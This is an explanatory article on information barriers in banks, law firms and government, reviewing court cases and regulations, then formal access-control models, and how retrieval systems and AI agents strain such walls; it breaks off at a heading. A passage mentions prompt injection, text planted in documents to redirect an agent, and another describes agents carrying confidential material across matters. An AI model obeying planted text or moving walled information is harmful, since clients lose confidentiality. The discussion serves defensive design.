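# Enforcing information barriers inside AI systems with access to privileged documents

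## What is an information barrier, and why does AI put it under strain?

An information barrier is a set of rules and controls that stops information held by one part of an organisation from reaching another. Banks keep one between the staff who advise companies on takeovers and the staff who trade shares. Law firms keep them between teams whose clients have opposing interests, and lawyers usually call these barriers ethical walls or screens. Government agencies use them to divide secrets among people who may all hold the same clearance.

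Large organisations need information barriers because they owe duties to many people at once. A client tells a law firm its plans on the understanding that they will stay with the lawyers doing its work, while another lawyer at the firm may be acting for that client's competitor. The firm can turn one of the two clients away, and often must. Where the rules let it keep both, it needs a barrier between the lawyers acting for each.

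### A bank, a law firm and an air base

In August 2005, investment bankers at Citigroup's Australian arm were advising Toll Holdings on a takeover bid for Patrick Corporation. They worked on what the bank called its private side, where staff see market-sensitive information. On the last trading day before Toll announced the bid, a trader on the public side, where staff do not see such information, bought more than a million Patrick shares for the bank's own account. The bankers noticed the purchases, an instruction to stop buying reached the trader, and he sold nearly 200,000 of the shares in the last half hour of trading. The Australian regulator sued, arguing that the instruction had let him guess the secret. It did not allege that he knew of the bid when he bought the shares.

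In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Citigroup Global Markets Australia Pty Limited* (2007), Justice Jacobson dismissed the case after finding that the trader had made no such guess and that the bank's barrier was adequate. He also endorsed earlier warnings about leaks through such barriers. Although the regulator lost, its argument still matters because an order to keep away from something can reveal what that thing is.

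The London law firm Freshfields was still acting for the retailer Marks & Spencer on one fairly small contract when a partner agreed to act for a group that wanted to take over the company, according to *Freshfields partner gets whacked 140000 over conflict of duties to concurrent clients* (2007). In 2004, Marks & Spencer won an injunction that stopped the firm from working on the bid. The Lawyer's *Freshfields off Green bid as injunction is upheld* reported that two appeal judges then refused the firm leave to appeal. The judge who granted the injunction could not see how any barrier would work when so many people at Freshfields already knew the retailer's confidential business. Three years later, the partner was fined £5,000 and £4,000.

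In the government case, FBI agents arrested Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, in April 2023 on suspicion of posting classified documents on the chat platform Discord. Teixeira had a top secret clearance and access to a top secret intelligence network because he helped keep the network running. *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), by the Department of the Air Force Inspector General, explains that his job required access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. Yet some staff believed that a clearance and a login amounted to approval to read anything they could find. Between the summer of 2022 and January 2023, members of the unit noticed four worrying incidents and supervisors twice ordered Teixeira to stop, but nobody gave security officials a full account. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined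 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel.

The unit had lost sight of need-to-know, the rule that a person sees information only if a current task requires it, whatever their rank. NIST's *need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a decision, made by someone who holds the information, that a particular person requires it for official duties. Need-to-know can lapse within hours, when the task ends, but an account keeps its permission to open a file until somebody changes it.

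The Department of the Air Force Inspector General also saw a weakness in the usual definition, which leaves the decision to whoever hands the information over. That works when people have to ask for a folder, but it works badly once they can search for themselves. Some newer security standards therefore also limit what a person may search for. These limits are important for AI systems, which mostly search for information on someone's behalf.

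### Two bidders, one document store

Suppose a law firm advises two rival bidders for the same company. Its work for each bidder is a separate matter, meaning one piece of work for one client, with its own file and team. Ana works only on Matter A, for the first bidder, and Ben works only on Matter B, for the second. A supervising partner may lawfully see both. The firm has connected one AI system to its whole document store.

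Firms can end up in this position in practice. In *Conflicts of interest*, the SRA, which regulates English solicitors, allows one firm to act for competing bidders when a business is sold through a structured auction, though not in a public takeover. Every client must give informed consent, either in writing or evidenced in writing, and it must be reasonable for the firm to act for them all. The firm normally needs separate lawyers for each client and a structural separation between them. A partner who sees both files departs from that separation, so suppose both bidders have also agreed to this, knowing that the partner will learn important things about each that the other will never hear.

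The partner always has permission to open files on both matters, but while drafting advice for Bidder A, their need-to-know covers only A's matter. A list of who may open which folder cannot reflect that difference, and an AI assistant that works with the partner's permissions can open everything the partner can.

Suppose the file for Matter A records the highest price that Bidder A will pay. That figure is confidential, the broadest category of protected information, which includes most of what a client tells its lawyers.

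Some of the file is also privileged, so the client may lawfully refuse to disclose it in legal proceedings. Privilege is narrower than confidentiality. In a dispute over Bank of England papers, the English Court of Appeal held that one form of it, legal advice privilege, did not cover memoranda prepared by the Bank's own employees. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal overturns legal advice privilege decision* (2003) explains that, on this ruling, legal advice privilege protects communications between the client itself and its legal advisers. So the firm's letter of advice about the price is probably privileged, while a spreadsheet by Bidder A's finance staff may be only confidential. MR's *Litigation Update* (2026), which reviews the year's English cases, warns companies that protection also depends on who is included in the work, how the material circulates and whether it stays confidential. If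 the letter of advice crossed the barrier, the client could therefore lose the right to withhold it in legal proceedings, as well as its secrecy.

Material nonpublic information (MNPI) is information that is not public and would matter to an investor deciding whether to trade. If Bidder A is a listed company, its plan to make a large purchase may well qualify, even if no lawyer has written about it. One document can fall into all three categories.

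The barrier applies regardless of these categories. For Ben, every document in Matter A is a walled document, including the emails about meeting rooms.

### How the AI system reads

Many workplace assistants that answer questions from an organisation's own documents use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes the common form, which works like this:

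1. Before anyone asks anything, software extracts the text of the documents and cuts it into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings near each other. A database stores the vectors.
3. Ana types a question, and the same embedding model turns it into a vector too.
4. The system finds the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's and copies them into the language model's input.
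5. The language model writes an answer from what is now in front of it.

A similarity search, not the language model, chooses the passages, and similarity is a poor guide to which side of a barrier a passage came from. Matters A and B concern the same target, auction and arguments about price. If Ana asks how much the client is prepared to bid, Ben's notes on Bidder B's limit may match her question about as well as anything in her own file. Unless some other control removes them, the notes go into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next output.

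An agent, in the sense that matters for barriers, is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps with tools such as search, email or file access, though Weber notes that the word has no settled meaning. The model itself can only produce text, so to use a tool it writes a request. The surrounding software, which holds the passwords and other credentials, carries out the request and can return the result to the model. The model uses the result to choose the next step, and continues until it determines that the task is complete. In the most autonomous systems that Weber surveyed, the number of steps is not fixed in advance and the user sees only the final result.

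Suppose Ana asks an agent to check a draft bid letter against everything the client has said about price. The agent runs a search and opens six documents. One of them refers to a seventh, so the agent opens that too. It keeps notes, rewrites two paragraphs of the letter and, if it has an email tool, emails the new draft to the team. Material from Matter B could enter whenever the agent reads a document, and material from Matter A could leave with the email. The notes may still exist next week. Any document the agent opens might also contain text planted to redirect it, which is known as prompt injection.

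*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), draws the same distinction between the two designs. It proposes a project on controlling what agents may do, and excludes RAG. It describes agentic systems as ones that fetch further material as they work, based on their instructions. NIST also asks the public how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and how to tell whether the user may see the combined answer. An agent working for the supervising partner raises that problem. The partner may read both bidders' price limits, but a memo comparing them, saved in the wrong folder, would give one bidder a decisive advantage in the auction. NIST was still collecting answers when the draft was written.

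### Where the strain comes from

In March 2026, Gabe Pereyra of Harvey, a company that sells an AI platform to law firms, described the problem for lawyers in *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026). He wrote that most firms enforce their ethical walls with software that checks new work for conflicts, access lists on the document store, restricted email groups, separate floors and written notices to the people concerned. These measures all control a person who is trying to reach a document. He argues that agents disrupt this arrangement in three ways.

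AI agents select documents themselves. A lawyer might ask an agent to review one section of a purchase agreement, and the agent might retrieve 50 documents. Some could come from the wrong side of an information barrier because a colleague misfiled them, or because a takeover target shares its name with an existing client.

Agents also carry context over time. An agent that learned Bidder A's limit on Monday could still have that figure in its notes when somebody assigns the agent to Matter B on Thursday. A lawyer in that position is supposed to notice the conflict and decline the work. Pereyra argues that an agent has no such instinct and will use whatever information it has to produce the best work it can.

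AI agents also work faster than supervisors can check. By his figures, a junior lawyer may review 30 to 50 documents a day, few enough for a supervisor to catch one that doesn't belong, while an agent reviews hundreds in minutes.

Harvey has a commercial interest in this argument. The post ends by advertising the company's ethical-wall software, and in July Harvey launched a version with Intapp (Harvey, 2026), whose conflict-checking systems many large American firms use. Intapp has the same interest, and similarly argues that existing walls "stop at the edge of the systems they were built for". Pereyra reports no measurements and no actual leak.

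Still, the designs Weber describes imply that agents choose what to read and that users often see only the outcome, so those points do not depend on his word. Two NIST staff members, who have nothing to sell, support his point about speed. They write in NIST's *Back to the Future* that agents can far surpass humans in speed and scale. They doubt that asking a person to approve each step will help much, since people who face a stream of requests soon click "allow" without reading. The point about memory is harder to judge in general because it depends on what a given product stores and who else can draw on it.

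Pereyra's account of how barriers worked before agents is the weak part of his argument. He writes that today's controls work because the boundaries are clear, but a few paragraphs later he writes that matter boundaries "aren't always clean". He also says that a human lawyer who runs into a restriction knows to stop. Teixeira, who was not a lawyer, received two direct orders to stop, and a colleague still caught him reading intelligence again. Human barriers have always leaked, but the leaks have probably stayed smaller because people read slowly, forget most of what they read and usually know whose side they are on. A firm that connects an agent to its whole document store can't count on any of these limits.

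So Ana and Ben both use the same system, and the partner asks it about both matters. Can such a system keep A separate from B? If one of the bidders asked after the auction, could anyone show that the system had kept them separate?

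## What have regulators and courts required of information barriers?

Regulators and courts have judged barriers between people for more than fifty years, and they apply two standards. American securities law requires a firm to write reasonable procedures and enforce them. When a former client objects to a firm acting for an opponent, English courts require a barrier that works. The accounting firm KPMG lost under this standard in 1998 despite taking many precautions.

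### How a secret left Merrill Lynch

In the spring of 1966, Merrill Lynch agreed in principle to lead the sale of $75 million of new bonds for Douglas Aircraft. Over the following weeks, Douglas repeatedly told Dean Woodman, one of the bankers on the deal, that its profits would be lower than it had expected. Blair (1970), a hearing examiner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later traced that news almost call by call in *In the Matter of Investors Management Co., Inc*.

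Woodman passed each new forecast to Archangelo Catapano, who covered the aerospace industry in Merrill Lynch's research department. This was company policy, because the bankers wanted the analyst's view before proceeding with an offering. Catapano had promised to discuss the figures with only two senior colleagues. In the spring, Douglas had forecast earnings of at least $4 a share, but on 20 June it reported that it had earned 49 cents a share in half a year and would roughly break even for the full year.

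Catapano had the news by early the next day. That afternoon he told salesmen who dealt with large investors, and they phoned their clients. One fund sold all 6,000 of its Douglas shares before the market closed. Douglas published even worse figures on the morning of 24 June, and its shares ended that day at 76, two days after some of the funds had sold at 90. *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* (Varn, 1984) recounts that Merrill Lynch was meanwhile buying Douglas shares for ordinary customers who knew none of this.

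Merrill Lynch settled with the SEC in November 1968 and adopted a policy that barred its underwriters from passing a client's confidential information to anyone not working directly on the offering. The SEC approved of the policy but took care not to say that it would protect the firm from liability in every case.

The analyst, Catapano, was the weak point. Woodman had a business reason to consult him, and only a promise kept Catapano from telling the salesmen what he learned. Firms now treat such a consultation as a wall-crossing, an approved and recorded decision to let a named person receive information from the other side of a barrier.

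### When the barrier holds and the customer loses

An information barrier can also hurt customers when it works. In the early 1970s, salesmen at the broker Shearson, Hammill recommended shares in Tidal Marine. Customers who bought the shares later sued, alleging that Shearson's corporate finance department had known about Tidal Marine's cash flow problems. Shearson answered that it had not known in time and that, even if it had, the law forbade it to use one client's secret to benefit other customers.

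The trial judge rejected that argument. By Varn's account, he held that a firm with inside information must either publish it or avoid both trading and recommending the shares. If Shearson lost business as a result, that was because it had chosen to owe duties to both sides.

He then had second thoughts, because his ruling might make it very hard for any firm to be both a company's banker and a broker in its shares. He referred the question to the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, and the SEC and two large Wall Street firms filed briefs. In *Slade v. Shearson, Hammill & Co., Inc.* (1974), the appeals court sent the case back for more fact-finding. A court approved a settlement in 1978, which left the question unanswered.

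If Shearson had told its salesmen to stop recommending Tidal Marine shares, those who had been promoting them could have guessed the reason. The Australian regulator thought someone at Citigroup had made this kind of guess. *The Chinese Wall*, by Lipton and Mazur, recommends that firms reinforce the barrier with restricted lists and a policy of making no recommendations. Another lawyer, Leonard Chazen, thought the barrier was enough by itself. Lipton and Mazur conceded that his position was easier to put into practice, but they doubted that courts would accept it or that ordinary investors expected it.

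Their approach has a further advantage if a firm applies it to every banking client from the start. Outsiders can then infer little from the firm's silence, because it is silent about every client. If it went quiet only when there was bad news, they could infer from its silence that the news was bad.

Poser (1988) explains in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* that Britain's Financial Services Act of 1986 and the rules under it made an information barrier a defence against many kinds of claim, including claims by the firm's own customers. American law at the time recognised this defence only for trading around a takeover bid. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, still lets staff in one part of a firm withhold what they know from another part, but the firm must take reasonable steps to keep the arrangement effective and to monitor it.

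### The American duty

Since 1988, US law has required every broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers and for itself) to have written procedures against the misuse of material nonpublic information (MNPI). This duty is now in Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act. The law firm Proskauer paraphrases it as requiring a firm to establish, maintain and enforce policies reasonably designed, given the nature of its business, to prevent misuse by the firm or its people.

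A firm can violate Section 15(g) without leaking anything, either by failing to enforce a good policy or by keeping one that no longer suits its business. If its procedures are sound and enforced, the firm has a defence even if one employee gets round them.

When an employee trades on inside information, the SEC may also pursue the employer. In 2014, Wells Fargo Advisors paid $5 million after one of its brokers bought shares in a company, having learned from a customer that a private equity firm was about to buy it. Mondaq's *SEC Charges Broker-Dealer for Failure to Protect Against Insider Trading by Employees* explains that the SEC had already charged the broker and brought this case over the firm's procedures. A year later, Citigroup Global Markets agreed to pay $15 million. LexBlog reports that the SEC accused it of failing to enforce its procedures for catching trades that might involve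 material nonpublic information. The penalty also covered a separate failure over an affiliate's trades.

### What examiners found at 19 firms

In September 2012, SEC staff published a summary of examinations at 19 broker-dealers, including six of the largest. The summary was not a ruling and did not accuse any firm of breaking the law. The first concern the SEC (2012) listed was the amount of informal, undocumented conversation between people who held material nonpublic information (MNPI) and people who could profit from it. According to Proskauer, firms considered some of these contacts too numerous to record and relied on general prohibitions and on employees to report themselves.

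The examiners also worried about senior executives whom firms classed as "above-the-wall". These executives received MNPI, and many of them also managed sales and trading. Some firms neither recorded what the executives had received nor restricted what they did next. Poser's article opens with a scene from *The Mikado* in which one man also holds conflicting roles. Pooh-Bah, who holds nearly every office of state, advises a generous wedding as Private Secretary but warns that he must insist on economy as Chancellor of the Exchequer. He and his questioner then cross the stage so that the Chancellor can't hear them, even though Pooh-Bah is the Chancellor.

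The partner who supervises Ana and Ben is in the same position. Both bidders have consented to this, unlike these banks' trading customers, but the partner still knows one bidder's limit while advising the other.

The more mundane gaps included glass walls in a few private-side offices, through which passers-by could read what was on display. Support groups such as IT and operations had access to secrets but sat outside the physical barriers. Some firms checked who sent and received emails but not the contents, excluded compliance and IT staff's emails from review, or did not monitor internal chat rooms.

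Other firms had better controls, including automated systems that showed deal information only to approved members of the deal team, and blocks on remote log-ins and downloads to removable drives. The SEC also praised firms that tracked which employees had opened electronic sources of confidential information. Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough* quotes the report's conclusion that firms "should continually reassess" where their MNPI comes from and how they use it.

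The report describes weaknesses but does not count leaks, and it could hardly have counted those that happened in unrecorded conversations. The examiners established that large firms with compliance departments, written policies and more than twenty years under the statute still could not reconstruct how information moved among their staff.

### Virtu's shared passwords

Virtu Americas executed share orders for large institutions and also traded with its own money. The customers' data would have been useful to its own traders, because an institution that had been buying a stock all day might well buy more the next day, and a trader who knew that could buy first. Virtu told customers that it kept the two businesses separate.

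The SEC (2023) announced a complaint alleging that, from January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at Virtu Americas and its affiliates could open a database of customers' completed orders. Access allegedly required only one of two generic logins, which staff widely knew and frequently shared. The records showed who the customer was, what it had bought or sold, how much and at what price. Yet Virtu had allegedly assured some customers that only employees who needed this information could see it, a group that did not include Virtu's own traders.

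The SEC also alleged that Virtu noticed deficiencies in August 2018 and did not fix them until the following April, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025). The law firm mentions gaps in both permissions and monitoring, and shared passwords tend to cause both. If fifty people use one login, nobody can tell from the login alone whether a trader or a settlement clerk opened a customer's records.

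The SEC argued that Virtu's procedures were inadequate and that Virtu had misled customers about them. It did not find that any Virtu employee had traded improperly. In August 2024, a judge refused to dismiss the case. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) reports that lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that there was no earlier case on point about Section 15(g).

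The SEC's case against Virtu ended without a trial judgment. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), the court entered a consent judgment on 2 December 2025 that permanently forbids Virtu Americas to violate Section 15(g) and orders it to pay $2.5 million. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC agreed to the dismissal of its other claims, including the fraud claims and all claims against the parent company.

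So a firm can pay millions for leaving a gap in its barrier, even without proof that any information passed through it. But settlements and examiners' opinions still mostly determine how good a barrier must be to count as "reasonably designed".

### KPMG and the prince

Between 1996 and 1998, KPMG's forensic accountants, who investigate facts for use in lawsuits, helped Prince Jefri of Brunei with major litigation. KPMG had 168 staff work for him. They learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it for him.

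KPMG also audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the government's reserves. Prince Jefri had chaired the agency until March 1998, when he fell out of favour with his brother, the Sultan. In July, about two months after KPMG had finished its last work for the prince, the agency hired the firm to trace money that had left its funds. KPMG knew that the investigation might lead to him, but it did not tell him about it or ask for his consent.

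KPMG put a barrier around the new project. The House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), a judgment of what was then Britain's highest court, describes it in detail:

- KPMG gave the project only to people who confirmed that they held none of the prince's confidential information. Eleven of the 50 or so had worked for him before, but KPMG maintained that none of the eleven knew anything confidential.
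- Most of the work took place in Brunei. Staff in London used a restricted room in a different building from the forensic department.
- The new team had its own file servers. KPMG deleted the electronic records of the prince's case from its systems, and its solicitors held the paper ones.
- The solicitors interviewed everyone on the new team about the old case. Those they interviewed swore affidavits that they had no confidential information from it.
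- The solicitors also looked for everyone who had worked for the prince. They reached 146 people, who confirmed that they had not discussed his affairs outside the team. They could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

Prince Jefri sued KPMG and won an injunction in September 1998. The Court of Appeal then ruled for KPMG (O'Hanlon, 1999, *Tuesday Law Report*), but in November the House of Lords unanimously ruled for the prince.

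Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, held that a former client must show that the firm has confidential information, that he has not consented to its disclosure, and that it is or may be relevant to a new matter in which another client's interests are or may be opposed to his. The burden then shifts to the firm to show that there is no risk of the information reaching the people working for the other side. The risk must be real and "not merely fanciful or theoretical", but, as *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* quotes him, "it need not be substantial".

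The Supreme Court of Canada had required clear and convincing evidence that a firm had taken "all reasonable measures" to prevent disclosure. Lord Millett adopted this test but made it stricter by replacing "all reasonable" with "effective". Under Section 15(g), a firm that has taken all reasonable measures has presumably done its duty. KPMG had not done its duty in this case, because a client who shares a secret is entitled to have it kept, however hard the firm tries.

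The barrier failed mainly because staff could carry information across it. KPMG had set it up for the occasion within a single department, and staff moved between that department's projects. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) reports that Lord Millett contrasted this with finance, where good practice called for permanent arrangements between separate departments. He thought that with so many people rotating, it would be very difficult to stop someone from unknowingly disclosing something. Separate servers and deleted files did not prevent this, because the prince's former advisers already remembered much of his information. The court was also unwilling to accept a barrier that relied on affidavits staff had sworn for the purpose.

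Lord Hope, another of the judges, explained why the court would not wait for a leak before acting. After a leak, it may be very hard to prove how the information got out, who passed it on and what harm followed. Everything is then likely to depend on the measures already in place.

### A barrier that an English judge accepted

Forensic accountants reacted badly to the ruling. Quick's *Big Five* (1999) reported that experts privately thought the new demands, which he said included separate dining areas, might be almost impossible to meet. A year later, the accountants' professional body issued guidance that mainly advised getting the client's consent wherever possible, according to Accountancy Age's *Chinese walls alert* (2000).

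A case that reached court within three months showed that the standard was strict but not impossible to meet. The accounting firm Robson Rhodes had been helping 659 members of a Lloyd's insurance syndicate to sue its auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster. In March 1999, Robson Rhodes announced that it would merge with Pannell Kerr Forster. The investors asked the court to stop the merger, which would make their own experts partners of the people they were suing.

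In *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood*, the judge, Laddie (1999), allowed Robson Rhodes and Pannell Kerr Forster to merge on conditions. Two partners and a senior manager were the only people still at Robson Rhodes who had worked closely on the case. The merging firms had to identify everyone at Pannell Kerr Forster who had worked on the syndicate's audits or on defending the lawsuits. Until judgment in those lawsuits, the three could not share premises or have any professional contact with anyone on that list.

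Laddie rejected the investors' argument that a barrier built after the problem arose could never satisfy the House of Lords. He took Lord Millett to mean only that permanent barriers are more likely to work than improvised ones, and said the real question was "will the barriers work?" He also refused to ban social contact because he thought it fanciful that details of the case would leak at a Christmas party.

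He was much less sympathetic to Robson Rhodes when it challenged the investors to describe how a harmful leak might happen. He held that they did not have to, because "it is impossible to tell in advance how mistakes might be made." This part of the judgment matters for any barrier whose workings the client can't see. The firm has to show that its barrier covers mistakes nobody has thought of yet, and physical separation does that better than a list of prohibited acts.

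Other English decisions that year were split. Humphreys' *Chinese walls* describes one in July that rejected a law firm's precautions as insufficient, and one in October in which the court tried to uphold a barrier while appearing to follow the strict test. The Freshfields injunction of 2004 fits a pattern in which English judges doubt that any barrier will hold if many people already know the confidential information, though a firm can move those people elsewhere if there are only a few.

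### The American rules for law firms

American lawyers follow rules that each state adopts, usually based on a model published by the American Bar Association. Model Rule 1.10 rests on an assumption much like Lord Millett's, that information moves within a firm. If one lawyer's duties to a client bar that lawyer from a case, normally nobody else at the firm may take it either.

Since 2009, the American Bar Association's Model Rules have allowed a firm to take a case despite a conflict that a lawyer brings from a previous firm, if it screens the lawyer in good time and gives them no part of the fee. The firm must also promptly write to the lawyer's former client, describe the screen and agree to answer objections. The former client can ask for certificates of compliance at reasonable intervals. Model Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter, through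 timely procedures that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information.

That wording is closer to Section 15(g) than to the House of Lords, but the exception is narrow. It wouldn't cover Ana and Ben, because their conflict is between two current clients of the same firm. An American firm would normally need informed consent from both bidders before a screen could help. Some states have declined to adopt the exception.

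Courts also rule on information barriers when one side asks them to disqualify the other side's lawyers. In *Kirk v. First American Title Insurance Co.* (2010), a lawyer had heard the plaintiffs' confidential views in a telephone call and later joined the firm defending the case. A California appeal court held that this did not automatically disqualify the whole firm, which could try to prove that it had screened him effectively. To do so, the firm must have set up the screen when the conflict first arose and taken steps to prevent information from passing. Sworn statements that nobody said anything are not enough. The House of Lords had told KPMG nearly the same thing.

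In *Cheng v. GAF Corp.* (1980), a federal appeals court in New York did not trust a screen at a firm of about 35 lawyers, even though the newly hired lawyer worked in a different department from the lawyers on the case. The judges were worried about everyday contact between colleagues in a small office. The Supreme Court later vacated the ruling on a procedural ground, so it is no longer binding.

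The American rules work best in the situation they were written for, where one identifiable person joins a firm with confidential information and everyone knows which information it is. They would suit KPMG's case less well, because 168 people held confidential information and already worked at the firm.

### Are these barriers mostly for show?

Poser accepted that barriers sometimes stop confidential information from moving, but found too little evidence of this to justify giving firms a legal defence for having one. He concluded that at some firms the barrier was "nothing but a convenient fiction" that helped them avoid liability. He also objected to barriers that work, because managers are supposed to supervise their firms and can't supervise what a barrier prevents them from seeing.

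The Law Gazette reported that the judge who first ruled against KPMG agreed with an Australian judge who had written of his ingrained scepticism about information barriers.

Varn had defended some barriers four years before Poser's article. He thought the law should accept that a secret stayed in one department unless the firm's own money was at stake. A firm that holds inside information about a company should therefore stop trading that company's shares for itself, because customers have no good reason to trust a barrier that the firm profits from breaching.

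This compromise has the same problem as Citigroup, because an order to stop trading can itself be a clue. A firm can reduce this risk if it stops trading on its own account in every company it advises as soon as the work begins, without giving a reason, but that costs money and an alert trader can still infer something from the halt.

Poser is right about the lack of evidence, and nothing in the record since 1988 measures how often barriers leak. Courts see only the barriers that somebody challenges, so those that work without dispute don't appear in case law, and the 2012 examiners reported weaknesses rather than leaks. Still, "convenient fiction" is too harsh as a general verdict. The conditions in the Robson Rhodes case were expensive, specific and easy for the other side to check. Poser worried mainly that a firm could escape liability by pointing to a policy, and the English courts have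 largely addressed this by making the firm prove that its barrier works.

### Five tests

The same five requirements recur in the cases and the examiners' report, although no single statute or judgment lists everything a barrier must do. All five were designed for people rather than for software that reads documents.

1. People on the wrong side must have no access. A rule against looking is not enough when the file is open, as the Virtu complaint shows. Access also has to end. Pinedo (2012), in *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, notes that banks gave outside investors individual passwords to online data rooms, but had no formal procedure for shutting out investors who had dropped out of a deal, or for closing the room when the deal was done.

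2. People who move must not carry information with them. This was KPMG's main difficulty. The 2012 examiners likewise found firms that did not systematically review transfers from the private side to the public side. A firm can revoke a login, but it can't revoke a memory, so it has to restrict what the person works on next. That is why the Robson Rhodes order followed three named people until the lawsuits ended.

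3. Somebody must control each wall-crossing. Merrill Lynch's analyst had a legitimate reason to hear the Douglas forecasts, and nobody watched what he did with them. Good practice is to approve the crossing, record who learned what, and check the trading that follows. In 2012, some firms gave traders MNPI through a formal, documented process and then did no focused review of their trades. The executives above the wall often skipped the process altogether.

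4. The barrier must be in place before the information can spread. Banks keep monitoring lists of companies about which they hold secrets, and a compliance group known as the control room decides which names go on them. Pinedo reports that some firms waited for a client to appoint them officially before adding its name, although their bankers might already know about the deal. Proskauer describes the opposite mistake, in which firms took a company off the list when a deal became public while their bankers were still working on it. Laddie did accept a late barrier, but he imposed it before the two firms had merged.

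5. The firm must be able to prove all this. In England it carries the burden of proof once the former client has made out the basic case, and the House of Lords gave little weight to assurances written for the court. Records made at the time are better, provided that they say something. The SEC's examiners would not accept a note that someone had reviewed a trade, and wanted at least a brief explanation of why the reviewer had cleared it. They were also concerned that some data rooms kept a log of who had opened which document only until the deal closed. A client who suspects a leak may well not ask until after that.

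## How do formal access-control models describe an information barrier?

Judges and regulators describe barriers with words such as "effective" and "reasonably designed", which a computer can't apply. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have tried to state such rules precisely enough for software to enforce. They call these mathematical statements access-control models, which are unrelated to language models.

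### Lists and roles

The simplest control is the access control list. Saltzer and Schroeder define it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as a list of the principals who may use an object. A principal is whatever the system grants permission to, usually a person's account. Ana and the partner are on the list for Matter A's folder, and Ben and the partner are on the list for Matter B's folder.

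A large firm has thousands of folders, and people change teams. Role-based access control saves some of the work of updating permissions. *Role hierarchies and constraints for lattice-based access control* (Sandhu, 1996) describes this approach, in which the firm attaches permissions to a role, such as "Matter A associate", and makes people members of it. When an associate leaves the team, an administrator removes one membership instead of editing the permissions on every folder.

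Lists and roles work well as long as somebody knows in advance who belongs where. Suppose Chloe, a tax lawyer who has seen neither bidder's file, could help on either matter. If the firm puts her on both lists, she can read both files. If it puts her on one, it has already chosen her matter, and if it puts her on neither, she can't help. The firm needs a rule that lets her read either file but bars her from the other once she has read one. A fixed list can't express this rule, because her permission depends on what she has already read. An administrator could remove her from Matter B's list the moment she opens Matter A's file, but then the administrator is applying the rule and the list only records the result.

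### Two rules from the military

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known early model for American military systems. Every document carries a label with a classification, such as secret, and a set of categories for its subject matter. Every program runs with a label of the same kind, which it gets from the person using it. The model then has two main rules:

- A program may read a document only if the program's label is at least as high as the document's and includes all its categories.
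- A program may write to a document only if the document's label is at least as high as the program's and includes all its categories.

The write rule stops a program that has read top secret files from copying their contents into an unclassified file. People often run software without knowing everything it does, so a program with hidden harmful code (a Trojan horse) could otherwise copy the files without its user's knowledge.

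Neither rule depends on what anyone has read before, so Chloe's problem remains.

### Brewer and Nash's rules

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), set out to model the code of practice for a market analyst, who must not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. They sort information into three levels:

- An object is a file with information about one company.
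- A company dataset is all the objects about the same company.
- A conflict-of-interest class is all the datasets of companies that compete with each other.

The system also keeps a table with a row for every user and a column for every object. Each cell starts as false and turns true when that user opens that object. A user's first request always succeeds. After that, the read rule lets the user open an object only if it belongs to a dataset they have already opened, or to a conflict class in which they have opened nothing.

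In symbols, let *x* be an object's conflict class and *y* its dataset. A user may open object *r* if and only if, for every object *c* that the user has already opened:

*x*(*c*) ≠ *x*(*r*) or *y*(*c*) = *y*(*r*)

In Brewer and Nash's example, the Bank-A dataset is in one class and the Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B datasets are in another.

1. A new analyst has opened nothing, so she may open anything. She picks Oil Company-A.
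2. She asks for Bank-A. It is in a different class from anything she has opened, so the system agrees.
3. She asks for Oil Company-B. It is in the same class as Oil Company-A but a different dataset, so the system refuses.
4. She asks for another Oil Company-A file. It is in a dataset she has already opened, so the system agrees.

If she had started with Oil Company-B, the rule would have closed Oil Company-A to her instead.

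So nobody can read more than one dataset in a class, and a firm needs at least as many analysts as the largest class has companies. It may need more if analysts choose freely which datasets to read. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who each cover a different car maker and have all chosen Oil Company-A as well, which leaves nobody to open Oil Company-B.

Brewer and Nash also tried to reproduce the Chinese Wall policy with Bell and LaPadula's labels, by giving each user a fixed set of categories that contains no conflict of interest. This works until a colleague falls ill and management wants another user to take over a dataset. To check for a conflict, the firm needs to know which datasets that user has already opened, and the labels record only which ones the user was allowed to open.

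The read rule still allows users to pass restricted information to each other. Suppose one analyst has opened Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and another has opened Oil Company-B and Bank-A. Both have obeyed the rule, but if the first copies information about Oil Company-A into a Bank-A file, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a write rule, under which a user may write to an object only if the read rule allows access to it and the user can read no unsanitised information from any other dataset.

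Sanitised information is disguised so that readers can't tell which company it came from. It has its own dataset and class, so everyone may read it. Brewer and Nash prove that when both rules are in force, unsanitised information never leaves its own dataset.

The proof assumes that sanitising works. Brewer and Nash report that it does in practice, given enough data to hide the source in, but they don't address whether a reader could infer the source. Sanitising is especially unreliable in an auction with two bidders. If Ben reads that "one bidder" will pay up to a certain figure, he can identify that bidder because he knows which one it isn't.

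### The two bidders under the published rules

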